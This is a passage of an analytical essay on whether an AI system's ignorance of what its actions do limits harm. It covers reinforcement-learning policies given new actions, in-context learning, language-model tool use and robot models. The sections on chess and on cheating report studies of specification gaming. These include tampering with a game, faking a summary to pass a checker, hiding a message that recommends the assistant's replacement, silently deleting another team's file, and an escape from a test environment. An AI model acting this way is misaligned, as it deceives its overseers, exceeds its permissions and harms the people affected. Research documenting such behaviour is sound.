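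The extension to partial observation holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that an agent can win these bets by moving at random after its first action, since it will eventually pass through the right state often enough. The agent only has to reason about which bet is more likely to win at the start, and it may reach a goal without ever learning that it has. This works only because the goals refer to the true state of the world and set no deadline.

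Suppose instead that the goal is for the camera to show a stone in the bowl. If the camera always shows the same picture, the agent's actions can't affect whether it reaches the goal, so it can be optimal without knowing anything about stones or bowls. Cifuentes leaves open how much an agent must know in less extreme cases. This question matters for real systems because developers often have to score them on sensor readings and logs.

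Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals can reveal the model. His bets compare a run of hits with a run of misses. With the 70% gripper, a perfect agent would rather bet on three hits in a row (probability 0.34) than on one miss (0.30), but would choose one miss over four hits in a row (0.24). Those two choices place the true probability of a hit between 0.68 and 0.73. So an agent only has to be good at a modest set of simple goals, rather than every conceivable goal, for its policy to contain an accurate model.

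### An agent with one trick

None of these results applies to an agent that pursues only a single goal. A policy that always types 23087 opens the banker's safe every time until the code changes, but it contains no information about what any other code would do. If someone offered it bets about the keypad, it would type 23087 again. By Moore's definition it can't open the safe, because it doesn't know what its action will achieve, even though the safe does open and the banker loses the money.

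A person who knows the code could write such a policy, or an optimizer could find it by trying many policies and keeping the one that scores best. As with the feed algorithm, a defender of premise 1 can reply that the harm isn't deliberate, so premise 4 has to cover it. An assistant needs a good model of what emails do if it is to do whatever its owner asks with an email account, but a policy can do damage by sending one particular email without having any such model.

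## What a trained policy does when its set of actions grows

If the owner of the Go program connects the robot arm without changing the network's weights, the arm's behavior depends mainly on which of the network's outputs drives it.

Networks trained by reinforcement learning typically have a fixed number of outputs, which determine the probability of each action, as *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The Go network has 362. Its earlier layers turn the board position into a list of numbers, h, and the last layer gives action i the score

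zᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ

where the weights wᵢ and the constant bᵢ belong to that action alone. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by computing e^zᵢ for every action and dividing by the total. Training sets wᵢ and bᵢ from games in which output i always did the same thing, so the output has no meaning beyond what it did in those games.

### An arm that no output drives

If all 362 outputs still place stones, the arm does not move. The owner also can't get a 363rd output from the network as trained. In *Breaking the Grid*, Hoppe, Akkerman and colleagues (2026) changed the actions available to policies they had trained to cross a maze. When the change required more outputs, the saved networks would not load.

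Action confinement still protects the lamp, because even a saboteur who controlled the program's outputs couldn't move the arm. The program's ignorance of lamps doesn't add to this protection, which ends when someone rebuilds the last layer.

### An arm on an untrained output

Rebuilding the layer is easy, but the new output starts with weights that no training has adjusted. Suppose that in one position the network scores its four best moves at 4, 1, 0 and −1, and the rest so low that they don't matter. Softmax then gives the arm a 1.7% chance of swinging if the new output scores 0, and an 87% chance if random starting weights give it a score of 6. The score depends on h, so it changes with the position. The arm might lie still for most of a game and then swing on several turns in a row, for reasons unrelated to what a swing does.

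Even the lower figure adds up. At 1.7% per move, the chance of at least one swing in 100 moves is 82%.

When a policy fires a new output arbitrarily, the harm depends on what a single action can do. An output that types one letter into an email will produce gibberish, because arbitrary firing almost never completes a long, coordinated sequence, but an output that forwards the whole inbox to every contact does harm the first time it fires.

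AlphaZero has an extra safeguard because its search can't choose the swing until the owner adds it to the rulebook. A program that picks moves directly from its policy network lacks this safeguard unless someone adds it.

Systems that store a score for every action in a table have a similar problem. de la Rosa, Dusparic and Cardozo (2026), in *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces*, add a new action to a Q-learner's table as a row of zeros. If the old actions have positive scores, an agent that always picks the highest score never picks the new one. But if every step carries a penalty and all the old scores are negative, zero is the highest score, so the agent will pick the new action at the first opportunity and, if the table is frozen, keep picking it forever.

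Their agents kept learning, so they could correct the zeros, but only by trying the new action. In a 9-by-9 grid, the researchers introduced a "jump" after 300 of 400 practice runs. By then an ordinary Q-learner had almost stopped exploring and kept to its old route. The researchers' version went back to choosing at random when the action appeared and found a better route that used the jump.

Engineers can also choose less arbitrary starting weights. For language models, *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* (2025) sets them so that the model is about as likely to choose a new action as to write that action's description.

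### An arm on an old output

The owner could reassign an existing output instead of adding a new one. Suppose the output for a point near the corner now sends whatever email draft is open. Strong players usually open near a corner, so in almost every game the program would choose that point because it is a good place for a stone, and a draft would be sent.

Hoppe and colleagues tested a milder version of this in their maze, where the agent combined pushes in several directions to reach a target. The agent lost 0.05 points per step and gained 10 for reaching the target, and a trained policy scored about 9.6. The researchers then shuffled the actuators, so a command that used to push the agent one way could now push it another. Every method scored −4.95, meaning the agent never reached the target within its 100 steps. The agent could see its position throughout, but its weights still linked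 each position to the old command.

Rewiring can be more dangerous than arbitrary firing because a trained policy uses a few outputs again and again and others hardly at all. Harm is nearly certain if the harmful effect is wired to an output the policy uses often, but may never occur if it is wired to a point where no good player would put a stone. The owner can't tell which case applies from the program's skill at Go, but could find out by counting how often it uses each output.

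### New actions on a familiar scale

A policy can sometimes use a new action sensibly without any training on it, if the action fits into an order the policy already uses. In the regular version of the maze, the directions are ordered around a circle, and the policy outputs numbers on a scale that follows that order. When Hoppe and colleagues added two directions, the scale was divided more finely, but neighbouring points on it still produced moves in similar directions. Their own method's median score fell only from 9.58 to 8.28, while an older method's fell from 9.57 to −4.45. Both methods failed with four extra directions, and with only two in a maze where the directions came in a random order.

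*NFQ2.0* (2025) describes a network that controls a motorised cart to swing a pole upright and keep it there. The network takes the state and a proposed action as input and returns a score for the pair, so it can score any motor speed, including one it has never tried. The researchers trained it with three speed settings (−300, 0 and 300) and then offered it 33, ranging from −500 to 500. With no further learning, the network used gentler settings to hold the pole steady and stronger ones to swing it up. The average error while balancing fell from 1.24 to 0.76 degrees, and the time to get the pole upright and stable fell from about 71 steps to 64.

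The number 500 was informative because it meant the same kind of motion as 300, only faster. That would not be true if something new happened between 300 and 500. If the cart had come off its rails at 400, the network would still have returned a score for 500, but with no information about the derailment.

Recommendation algorithms use a similar trick because every new product or post adds an action. *Hierarchical Semantic RL* (2025) gives each item a code in a fixed set of coordinates that reflect its meaning. The policy outputs a code, and another program looks up the matching item, so new items never require new outputs. The policy then depends on whoever assigns the codes. If a code captures a post's topic but not the fact that the post is a scam, the policy will promote the scam as readily as an honest post on the same topic.

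### Choosing tools from a record of what they do

Many tools differ in kind rather than in strength, as a trampoline and a conveyor belt do. *Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning* (Jain, Szot and Lim, 2020) presents a policy designed to choose among such tools zero-shot, based on a record of each tool's behaviour.

1. People collect observations of every tool away from the task. In the main experiments, a test ball hits the tool from various directions and at various speeds, and the observations are the ball's paths.
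2. An encoder compresses all the observations of tool i into a short list of numbers, cᵢ. It learns to do this by trying to reconstruct the original paths from the compressed version, and it trains only on the training tools.
3. A utility network f takes cᵢ and the current state s and returns a score for using that tool now.
4. Softmax turns the scores of the available tools into probabilities:

π(aᵢ | s, A) = e^f(cᵢ, s) / Σⱼ e^f(cⱼ, s)

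Here A is the set of available tools, and the sum runs over all of them. Suppose a conveyor belt scores 2, a cannon 1 and a bucket 0. The policy then picks the belt 67% of the time. If someone adds a fan that scores 3, the policy picks the fan 64% of the time and the belt 24%. Adding the fan doesn't require a new output, because the same utility network scores every tool.

Without countermeasures, a policy trained like this overuses a few tools and learns little about the rest. Jain and colleagues therefore gave it a different random selection of tools in each training run and rewarded it for varying its choices.

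The researchers built a benchmark called CREATE, with 2,111 tools and 12 tasks, in which an agent places tools to guide a ball to a goal. The agent trained with about half the tools and never used the test tools before the test. Their method did better on new tools than the alternatives they tried. One alternative used an ordinary policy and replaced each tool it chose with the most similar new one, a careful version of reusing an old output. It did well with the training tools and poorly with new ones, because tools that the encoder represents as similar aren't always interchangeable in the task.

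In a harder test, the policy had to use whole classes of tools it hadn't seen in training. For example, it trained with trampolines and cannons, then had to use fans and conveyor belts. The gap between training and test performance grew, but the policy still succeeded reasonably often. Its mistakes included misjudging which way a belt moved.

Jain and colleagues also measured how much practice the records saved. On one task, a policy trained from scratch with the new tools needed around 3 million steps to match what their policy achieved with no practice. An ordinary policy that kept its earlier training but had a new last layer needed more than a million.

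The policy depended on people to supply the observations. Jain and colleagues assumed these were available and left it to future work for an agent to gather its own. The policy could learn only what the observations recorded about a tool. They recorded a ball's path, so it could learn that a cannon sends a ball to the right, but not that the cannon is loud or might hit someone. A developer who supplies records of a new actuator therefore adds to what the system knows, but may leave it just as ignorant of the harm the actuator could do.

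*Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set* (Chandak et al., 2019) describes a policy whose number of parameters doesn't depend on the number of actions, but the policy has to keep learning as actions arrive. *Zero-Shot Action Generalization with Limited Observations* (Alchihabi, Zhang and Guo, 2025) keeps the zero-shot approach and cuts the number of observations per tool from 45 to between 5 and 9. Its encoder compares observations across tools, and its policy also trains on imaginary tools that blend the descriptions of two real ones. The table gives the share of attempts in which the ball reached the goal with new tools.

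| Task | Jain and colleagues' method, 5 observations | Alchihabi and colleagues' method, 5 observations | Jain and colleagues' method, 9 observations | Alchihabi and colleagues' method, 9 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 3% | 23% | 5% | 21% |
| Navigate | 2% | 13% | 0% | 16% |
| Obstacle | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8% |

The newer method is clearly better, but it still fails in most attempts. After seeing a tool five times, the policy often uses it, but rarely well.

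### Frozen weights and changing behaviour

None of these policies learns about a tool from using it. If a belt runs the wrong way, the policy will make the same mistake in the next attempt. The frozen weights don't explain this, because a system can learn without changing its weights.

One rule for playing slot machines is to try each machine once, then stick with the one that paid most. A player who follows this rule will behave differently in two casinos without ever editing it, because the rule takes the history of payouts as an input. A frozen network can do the same if its input includes its earlier actions and their results. Its policy is then π(a | h), where h is now the whole history. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that such a policy itself works as a learning algorithm, since it takes in past experience and outputs the next action.

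This gives a more useful test than asking whether the weights are frozen. Take two histories, h and h′, that end in the same observation and differ only in what happened when the system used its new actuator. In one history the arm moved a stone, say, and in the other it broke a lamp. If

π(a | h) = π(a | h′)

for every action a and every such pair of histories, the system can't learn from experience what the actuator does. AlphaZero's network is in this position, because its input contains only the state of the game, and a broken lamp doesn't appear there. If the probabilities can differ, premise 3 of the argument that ignorance protects is in doubt.

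In-context reinforcement learning trains networks to make good use of this freedom. An early method is RL², which Duan and colleagues introduced in 2016. The network gets several attempts at each of many training tasks, and its memory carries over from one attempt to the next. Ordinary reinforcement learning then adjusts the weights to increase the total reward, which favours networks that use the early attempts to find out what works. In 2023 DeepMind applied the idea on a much larger scale. Its Adaptive Agent could work out the hidden rules of new tasks in a simulated 3D world within a few attempts, about as quickly as people.

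Algorithm Distillation (Laskin et al., 2022) trains a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on logs of a simple learner practising many tasks. The logs record everything the learner does, including its early, unskilled attempts, and the transformer learns to predict the learner's next action from the log so far. Because the learner improves over the course of each log, the transformer has to reproduce that improvement to predict well. On a new task, the transformer then gets better with experience while its weights stay fixed.

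*Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) describes a transformer that was trained on small, randomly generated decision problems, then frozen and tested on a 3-by-3 grid with a cliff. It had never trained on a grid. It received no coordinates, only random numerical codes for each combination of state and action, so its input didn't show which action meant "up". After 100 learning updates, all within the network's processing of its input, it reached the goal in every attempt, taking 4.56 steps on average when the best possible average was 4.50.

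What the network learns this way may be hard to find from outside. Fang (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a transformer on navigation tasks modelled on rodent experiments. The transformer stored intermediate results in its memory of past steps and retrieved them when it had to decide, a strategy that matched neither standard model-free learning nor standard planning. Inspecting the weights before deployment can at most show that the network is able to learn about a new arm, because the facts about that particular arm enter its memory later.

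### Learning an action's effect by using it

Most of this work changes the tasks but keeps the actions the same. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces*, Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues (2023) asked what happens when the actions are new too. Their agent has to find a hidden goal in a dark grid, where it sees only its own coordinates. Each action is a fixed sequence of three moves, such as up, up, left. With five basic moves, including staying put, there are 5³ = 125 such actions. They used 50 for training and held back the other 75.

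Algorithm Distillation adapted to new goals but not to new actions. It has one output per action, so it couldn't accept a larger set without a new last layer and more training. It also succeeded less often when researchers kept the number of actions at 50 but shuffled them or replaced them with unfamiliar ones. Training it on shuffled actions didn't help. The network could learn from its history, but its last layer still tied each output to its old meaning.

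Sinii and colleagues removed that layer. Their version, Headless-AD, represents each action by a random vector, a list of numbers that serves as its name. The model takes as input the names of all the available actions, followed by the history of which ones it used and what happened. It then outputs a vector, and the system performs the action whose name is most similar to it. During training, the researchers drew new names at every step, so to predict well the model had to infer what each action did from the history instead of memorising names.

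With its weights frozen, Headless-AD found the goal in about 87% of attempts, averaged over familiar, shuffled and entirely new sets of actions, including a set of all 125. It also learned to play rows of simulated slot machines. It trained on rows of at most 20 machines, but on rows of 50 it did as well as Thompson sampling, a standard statistical method for this problem.

The model learned all this by trying actions, and in the dark grid it used 57 different ones on average. This is harmless when the worst result is a wasted move, but an email account offers actions that nobody should try even once. Sinii and colleagues warn that the model might perform harmful actions before it learns that they are inappropriate.

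How much a system experiments also depends on details of its training. The researchers trained another version of Headless-AD with a different measure of error, without changing the rest of the design. This version tried only two or three of the slot machines before settling on one, and it scored much worse. If both versions were given the same new actuator, one might test it at once while the other ignored it.

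### Where in-context learning falls short

Poor exploration is a common weakness. In *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver* (2025), a transformer had to cross unfamiliar maps of a frozen lake without falling into holes. It improved with experience and almost always avoided the holes, but sometimes walked the same loop until time ran out. In the large majority of its failures, it had not explored the whole map. A system like this may never discover what a new arm can do, but that protects the lamp only as long as nobody trains the system to explore better.

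A trained policy also needs time to experiment before its set of actions changes again. *Learning-Guided Sparsification of Dynamic Graphs in Robotic Exploration* (2026) planned to use in-context learning for a robot that chooses where to go next, but dropped the idea because every move changed the set of available moves, so the robot could never build up experience of any of them. Learning to use an arm that stays connected for weeks is much easier.

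In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) trained one transformer on 209 tasks in ten areas, including driving, robot control and the heating of buildings. They held back 46 tasks for testing. Given a short record of an expert at work, the frozen model reached at least 78% of the expert's performance on the new tasks in four of the areas. In eight of the ten areas, it did about as well when it started from an empty history instead of an expert's record.

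A good score on a new task doesn't prove that the model learned the task while attempting it, since the task may resemble something from training. On the training tasks, the researchers did see it improve from one attempt to the next in most areas, although in some it was close to expert level from the start. The model's history also has a maximum length, and when it is full, the oldest step drops out. If that step was the only record of the arm breaking a lamp, the model could break another.

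Vintix II still can't accept every actuator. Tasks with the same observation and action format share an encoder and a decoder, the parts of the network that translate into and out of the common transformer. A robot with a different number of joints may need a new encoder and decoder, and until someone trains them, untrained outputs control the joints. Polubarov and colleagues say this keeps current models from transferring to entirely new areas. Language models are less limited in this way because they can operate very different tools by writing text.

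## Language models handed new tools

A language model outputs tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and still does so after someone connects it to an email account. The connection is an ordinary program that looks for requests in the model's text and carries them out. The model therefore gains an actuator while its action space stays the same, as the Go program did when one of its old outputs began to send emails. The Go program's input didn't show the new connection, but a language model's input can describe it in plain English.

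### One email, step by step

Suppose the Go program's owner wants to move Friday's match to Saturday and asks a language model with frozen weights to arrange it through an email account the model has never used.

1. A program called the client puts an entry for the tool into the model's input, along with the owner's request. The entry has a name (`send_email`), a purpose ("Send an email to a recipient") and three arguments to fill in: recipient, subject and message.
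2. The model writes a call. It fills in Ms Park's address as the recipient, "Friday's match" as the subject and "Could we play on Saturday instead?" as the message.
3. The client recognises the format and passes the arguments to the mail software, which sends the email.
4. The client adds the outcome to the model's input as text, such as "Message sent".
5. The model continues from this longer input and tells the owner that it has written to Ms Park.

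If the mail software had returned "address not found", the model could have asked the owner for another address, which would be a simple case of in-context learning. The model uses `send_email` zero-shot, but its use of tools in general usually isn't zero-shot, because developers train models to write calls on other tools.

The entry for `send_email` contains very little information. It leaves out that Ms Park will read the message, that she may have plans on Saturday, and that nobody can unsend the email once she has read it. The model's knowledge of these things comes from pretraining, the first stage of its training, in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text. That text includes many accounts of emails, command lines and payments, and of how people have misused them. In Moore's example of the safe, the entry corresponds to the paper with the combination on it, and pretraining has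 already supplied the knowledge of what a safe is and why someone might want to open one.

The email account gives the model a new way to act but hardly any new knowledge, while a search tool would add both. Premise 2 of the argument that ignorance protects is that the system's world model doesn't represent the harmful effects of its actions. For a language model like this one, that premise is false even before it is given any tools.

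### A common format for tools

Developers used to write a separate connection for each combination of AI application and service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) replaces these with one shared format. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in November 2024, according to *OSWorld-MCP* (2025). A service such as a calendar or a bank runs an MCP server that offers one or more tools, and any application with an MCP client can connect to it.

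In the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (2026), the client sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with the name and description of each tool, such as `get_weather` for the current weather in a given place. The protocol's designers intend tools to be "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and call them automatically. If the server's operator adds a tool, it can appear in the next reply, and the model can use it without retraining.

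Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, describe each tool as a set of four items: a name, a description, a schema (the list of arguments and their types) and an implementation, which is the code that does the work. The model never sees the implementation. Given a request q, it picks the tool t with the highest

P(t | q, name, description, schema)

The model therefore cannot distinguish two tools with identical entries but different code until they return results. Like the robber in the vault, it must act the same way in situations that look the same. If a tool that sends emails also copies each one to the whole company, and this appears in neither the entry nor the result, even a model with a thorough knowledge of email will mispredict what the tool does.

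Anyone can publish an MCP server, and many publishers describe their tools badly. Wang and colleagues examined 10,831 servers and found wrong explanations of arguments on 3,449 and missing descriptions of return values on 3,093. When several servers did the same job, models chose the one whose description met the researchers' standard 72% of the time, against a baseline of 20%. This shows how much models rely on descriptions, including ones they can't check. If a tool sends emails but its description says it saves drafts, a model may send an unfinished message while trying to be careful.

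### What the description adds

Researchers can separate the effect of a tool's description from that of earlier training by changing one and keeping the other. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) first removed the list of tools. They gave six open models 300 requests, ten times each, and asked which tool they would call. For a typical request, a model named the same tool in 61% to 78% of its tries, depending on the model. When the researchers supplied a tool's name but not its arguments, the models also tended to invent similar arguments each time. This consistency shows that the models had strong expectations about tools before seeing any, though not that those expectations were accurate.

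The same researchers then gave tools unfamiliar names but kept their descriptions. In one example, `send_email` became `msg_dispatch`, still with the description "Send an email to a recipient", and the only other tool on the list searched for recipes. The description was enough to identify the right tool, but two small models chose wrongly about half the time across the full set of requests. In some of these errors, the model called a tool by its old name, which was no longer on the list.

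*Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) reports a large drop in performance after even slight misspellings of tool names. But *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) replaced the names of 15 tools with numbered labels, and one small model still made no mistakes. The table shows how often models called the right tool in these three studies, all of which kept the tool descriptions the same.

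| Model | New names | Right tool, original names | Right tool, new names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Unfamiliar, such as `msg_dispatch` | 77% | 50% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | Unfamiliar, such as `msg_dispatch` | 81% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Slightly misspelled | 58% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Numbered, such as `tool_07` | 100% | 80% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Numbered, such as `tool_07` | 100% | 100% |

The rows show that a description can be enough for a model to use a new tool, but that small models often fail to use the description. The studies used different requests, so the rows can't be used to rank the models.

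Habit seems to be a large part of the reason. Qi and colleagues sorted requests by how consistently a model had named its favourite tool, then replaced that tool with an equivalent under another name. The error rate of the larger Qwen model they tested, with 27 billion parameters, rose from 9.5% on requests where its habit was weakest to 60.4% where it was strongest. When the available tool matched the habit, the error rate stayed around 2%. The researchers also reduced errors without retraining, by detecting when a model's habit conflicted with the tool list and strengthening its attention to the names and descriptions already in its input. Averaged over six versions of the tool lists, this cut wrong choices from 36% to 10% for the Llama model and from 32.5% to 8% for the smaller Qwen model.

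Training can also reduce a model's reliance on names. *Hammer* (2024) presents a small model whose performance fell much less than a comparable model's when the researchers replaced names with random strings.

A description only helps if it is specific. Elder, Murthi and colleagues (2025), in *Live API-Bench*, turned 11 databases into more than 2,500 working tools and replaced the names of the tools and their arguments with uninformative ones. Performance fell by only about 3% on a set of tools that each had a detailed description and answered one particular kind of question. It fell almost to zero on two sets that relied on general operations such as filtering and sorting. But the agents had completed at most 17% of those tasks with the original names, so their scores had little room to fall.

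None of these experiments removes what the model learned in pretraining. A model that reads "Send an email to a recipient" under a meaningless tool name still has to know what an email is. To test how well a description works without that knowledge, researchers would need a tool whose effects resemble nothing in the training text, and such tools are hard to invent. The tools people connect in practice do familiar things, so the description mostly has to identify which one.

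### From a handful of tools to thousands

Tool use by language models developed quickly. In 2023 researchers at Meta introduced Toolformer, a model that learned from its own attempts when calling a tool, such as a calculator, would help it predict the text that followed. ToolLLM followed later that year, with 16,464 tools and more than 126,000 examples, according to Elder and colleagues. With so many tools, the question became whether a model could use ones it hadn't practised with.

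By early 2026 there were at least eight benchmarks of MCP tools, counting *MCP-Atlas* (2026) and those it cites. *MCP-Universe* (2025) uses 11 real servers for work such as planning routes, analysing finances, managing code and designing in 3D. Some of its tasks have correct answers that change over time, so it checks whether the model completed the task instead of using another language model as judge, which may not know the current answer. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026) gives scores of 44% for OpenAI's GPT-5 at its high setting and 33% for Grok-4.

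These scores are from 2025, and both models have much newer successors, so the scores are weak evidence of what the best models can do in December 2026. The kinds of failure are more informative. Models misread ambiguous schemas and had trouble navigating large numbers of tools. In Elder and colleagues' tests of models from 2024, agents often repeated a step that hadn't worked. The best agent completed 50% of the tasks with specific tools, and 71% after the researchers removed nine-tenths of the tools it didn't need.

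Ignorance offers some protection in a few of these failures, since a call to a tool that isn't on the list does nothing. But the models mostly failed on details such as which tool to call, in what order and with which arguments. Better descriptions and more practice can fix these mistakes, and a model that makes them may still understand what a payment is. The mistakes can also do harm, for example by sending a payment to the wrong person.

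### Chess with a command line

A chess program and a language model can use the same actuator very differently. In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave several language models a command line, which lets a user run programs and change files by typing. It asked them to beat a strong chess engine. Some of the reasoning models among them, which work through a problem in text before acting, tampered with the game instead of playing it out.

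The chess version of AlphaZero would not change the stored game if given the same command line, even if someone added outputs for typing. The rules it was given don't describe the computer that stores the board. It plays far better chess than the language models, but it cannot represent the idea that changing the stored game could change who wins.

The language models could represent this from the start, because their training text covers both chess and how computers store data, and they only had to combine the two. They also had more reason to look for another method, since the engine was the better player. People who argue that any channel is enough have long suggested that a capable system could win at real-world chess by switching the pieces while its opponent looks away. The models did something similar on a computer, without having to discover that the world extends beyond the board.

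Chess alone is limited evidence about how models behave in general. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, described the chess study as a single toy setting and built eight others. Every leading model they tested gamed its tasks at least some of the time in most of these settings.

In one setting, a model has a command line and must complete a set of written tasks, but the file describing one task is empty. The model has information showing that a program will check only that every task has an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model from 2025, found that an article it was supposed to summarise was missing, read the checking program's code, and then made up a summary. Each command it used was routine, but the trick depended on understanding what the checker would accept.

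In another setting, the model is an email assistant with only two actions: labeling a message READ or IGNORE. One message recommends that the user replace the assistant with a better one. The researchers checked whether models hid this message more often than a similar one about replacing a different assistant. The Go program could output the same two labels, but it couldn't decide to hide a message based on the message's content.

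### Whether a model uses what it knows

A model may know how to cheat and still not do it. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of AI safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one run, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

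The rates below come from Gray Swan's tracker and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
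| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly 80 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. A difference in knowledge is unlikely to explain this, because GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable models available and surely understands the shortcuts that weaker models take. Its low rate probably comes mostly from how OpenAI trained it.

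Low rates in tests don't rule out serious incidents. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's tests of what models can do. According to CyberScoop, AISI's researchers found no relation between how capable a model was and how readily it cheated, and they suspect training methods are responsible.

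Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues have more direct evidence that training matters. They compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had made the second model from the first, mainly by using reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The second model gamed its tasks more often in every pair, by 32% to 170%. Part of the increase reflects skill, because some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. Telling a model not to exploit a particular feature of its task, without changing its weights or tools, also made cheating much rarer but didn't eliminate it.

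Other agents can influence a model too. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see their teammates' submissions. When they learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there were any submissions to see. After seeing a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated.

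A teammate's submission shows an agent how to cheat, so some of this increase could come from new knowledge. To test for other causes, Vaid kept the cheat the same and changed only its label. Nearly every agent copied the cheat when it was labelled as accepted, and a smaller majority copied it when it was labelled as rejected. The cheating also carried over to a different problem with no submissions to copy, where the rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that hadn't seen any submissions. A model that rarely cheats when tested alone may therefore cheat much more once it has a tool that lets it read other agents' work.

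## Robots given a new body

Suppose the Go program's owner asks a robot to put the stones back in their bowl. The robot needs to know what to do (task knowledge), including which objects are the stones, which is the bowl, and that the lid has to come off first. It also needs to know how to move its particular arm so that the gripper closes on a stone without pushing it off the table (motor knowledge). Language models have plenty of task knowledge but much less motor knowledge, because people rarely write down how far they bend their elbow when they pick something up.

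A robot given a new body keeps its knowledge of the task, but some of its motor knowledge becomes wrong. If ignorance still limits what systems with broad world knowledge can do, the effect should be clearest in such robots.

### From pictures to motor commands

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Developers usually start with a model already trained on pictures and text from the internet. They then train it on recordings of robots at work, many of them controlled remotely by people.

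RT-2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, outputs its commands as action tokens, much as it outputs words. Most of the numbers in a command set how far the hand moves or turns. RT-2 divides each number's range into 256 steps, each represented by a token. If forward movement ranged from −5 to 5 centimetres, for example, step 179 would move the hand about 2 centimetres forward.

Many newer models generate continuous numbers instead. One is π0.7, a model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence that Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, described in April 2026. It attaches a smaller network, the "action expert", to a vision-language model. The action expert starts with random numbers and corrects them in five steps until they form a sequence of 50 commands, enough for one second of movement on most of the company's robots. The training method is called flow matching. It blends a recorded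 motion y with random noise ε in varying proportions s,

x = (1 − s)ε + s·y

and the network learns to predict y − ε, the direction from the noise to the real motion. If the noise for one joint is 0.9 and the recorded value is 0.4, the direction is −0.5, and five steps of −0.1 lead from one to the other.

With either method, a command's effect depends on the robot's body. Turning the third joint by 0.4 radians might lift one robot's hand and drive another's into the table. Many systems therefore output a target position for the hand, and an ordinary program calculates the joint angles from the arm's measurements (inverse kinematics). Part of the motor knowledge then comes from whoever supplies that program.

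### Skills that move between familiar robots

RT-2 was mainly a test of task knowledge. It succeeded in 62% of attempts in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for its predecessor, RT-1. It could carry a drink can to a photograph of a named celebrity, although it hadn't learned who the celebrity was from any robot recording. But it was tested on the same robot used in training, and it didn't learn any new movements from internet data.

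Later in 2023, the Open X-Embodiment project pooled more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot at 21 institutions. In tests where each laboratory had little data, RT-1-X, a model trained on this mixture, had an average success rate 50% higher than the methods individual laboratories had developed for their own robots. A larger model, RT-2-X, used Google's robot to perform skills that appeared only in another robot's recordings. It succeeded 76% of the time, against 27% for RT-2. RT-2-X had already been trained on a lot of data from Google's robot, and the skills involved distinctions such as placing an apple on a cloth or near it, so much of what transferred was probably task knowledge.

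Gemini Robotics 1.5 extended this to robots that look less alike. According to Google DeepMind (2025), it can transfer motions learned on one robot to another without being specialised for each, using a technique the company calls "motion transfer". A humanoid could perform tasks that the training data showed only on a pair of table-mounted arms, although the data also included the humanoid doing other tasks.

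Physical Intelligence also tested its models first in new rooms and then on a new body. In April 2025, it presented π0.5 as a model that could clean up kitchens and bedrooms it had never seen. A year later, Ai and colleagues gave π0.7 the harder test of folding a shirt with two UR5e arms. Most of their laundry-folding data came from small, light arms, and none came from the UR5e, a longer and much heavier industrial arm.

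π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time at folding a shirt with robot arms it had never used for that task. Ten expert human operators, who had also never folded a shirt with those arms but had an average of 375 hours of experience controlling robots remotely, succeeded 80.6% of the time. A second model helped π0.7 by generating pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds later.

π0.7 did more than replay the old movements. People controlling the small arms often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table, but π0.7 gripped it from directly above, which suits the UR5e better. However, its training data included the UR5e doing other jobs, such as putting a bag in a backpack. The experiment shows that a model can combine task knowledge from one robot with motor knowledge of another. It doesn't show that the model could control an arm it knew nothing about.

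### Bodies absent from the training data

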